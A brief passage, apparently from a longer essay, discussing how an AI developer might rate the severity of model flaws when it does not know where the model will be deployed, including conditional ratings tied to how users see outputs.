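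They also disagree about how much a developer should assume when it doesn't know where people will use its model. Rating every flaw for the most dangerous possible product would make almost everything Critical, which is useless for setting priorities, while rating flaws for an ordinary chatbot would understate the risk at the hospital. A developer could instead publish a rating with conditions, such as "Low if the user can see both documents, High if the user sees only the summary", so that the hospital's supplier would know which rating applied. This works only for conditions the developer has thought of, and it doesn't help with a model that gives out instructions for a weapon, because those are dangerous in any product that displays them.
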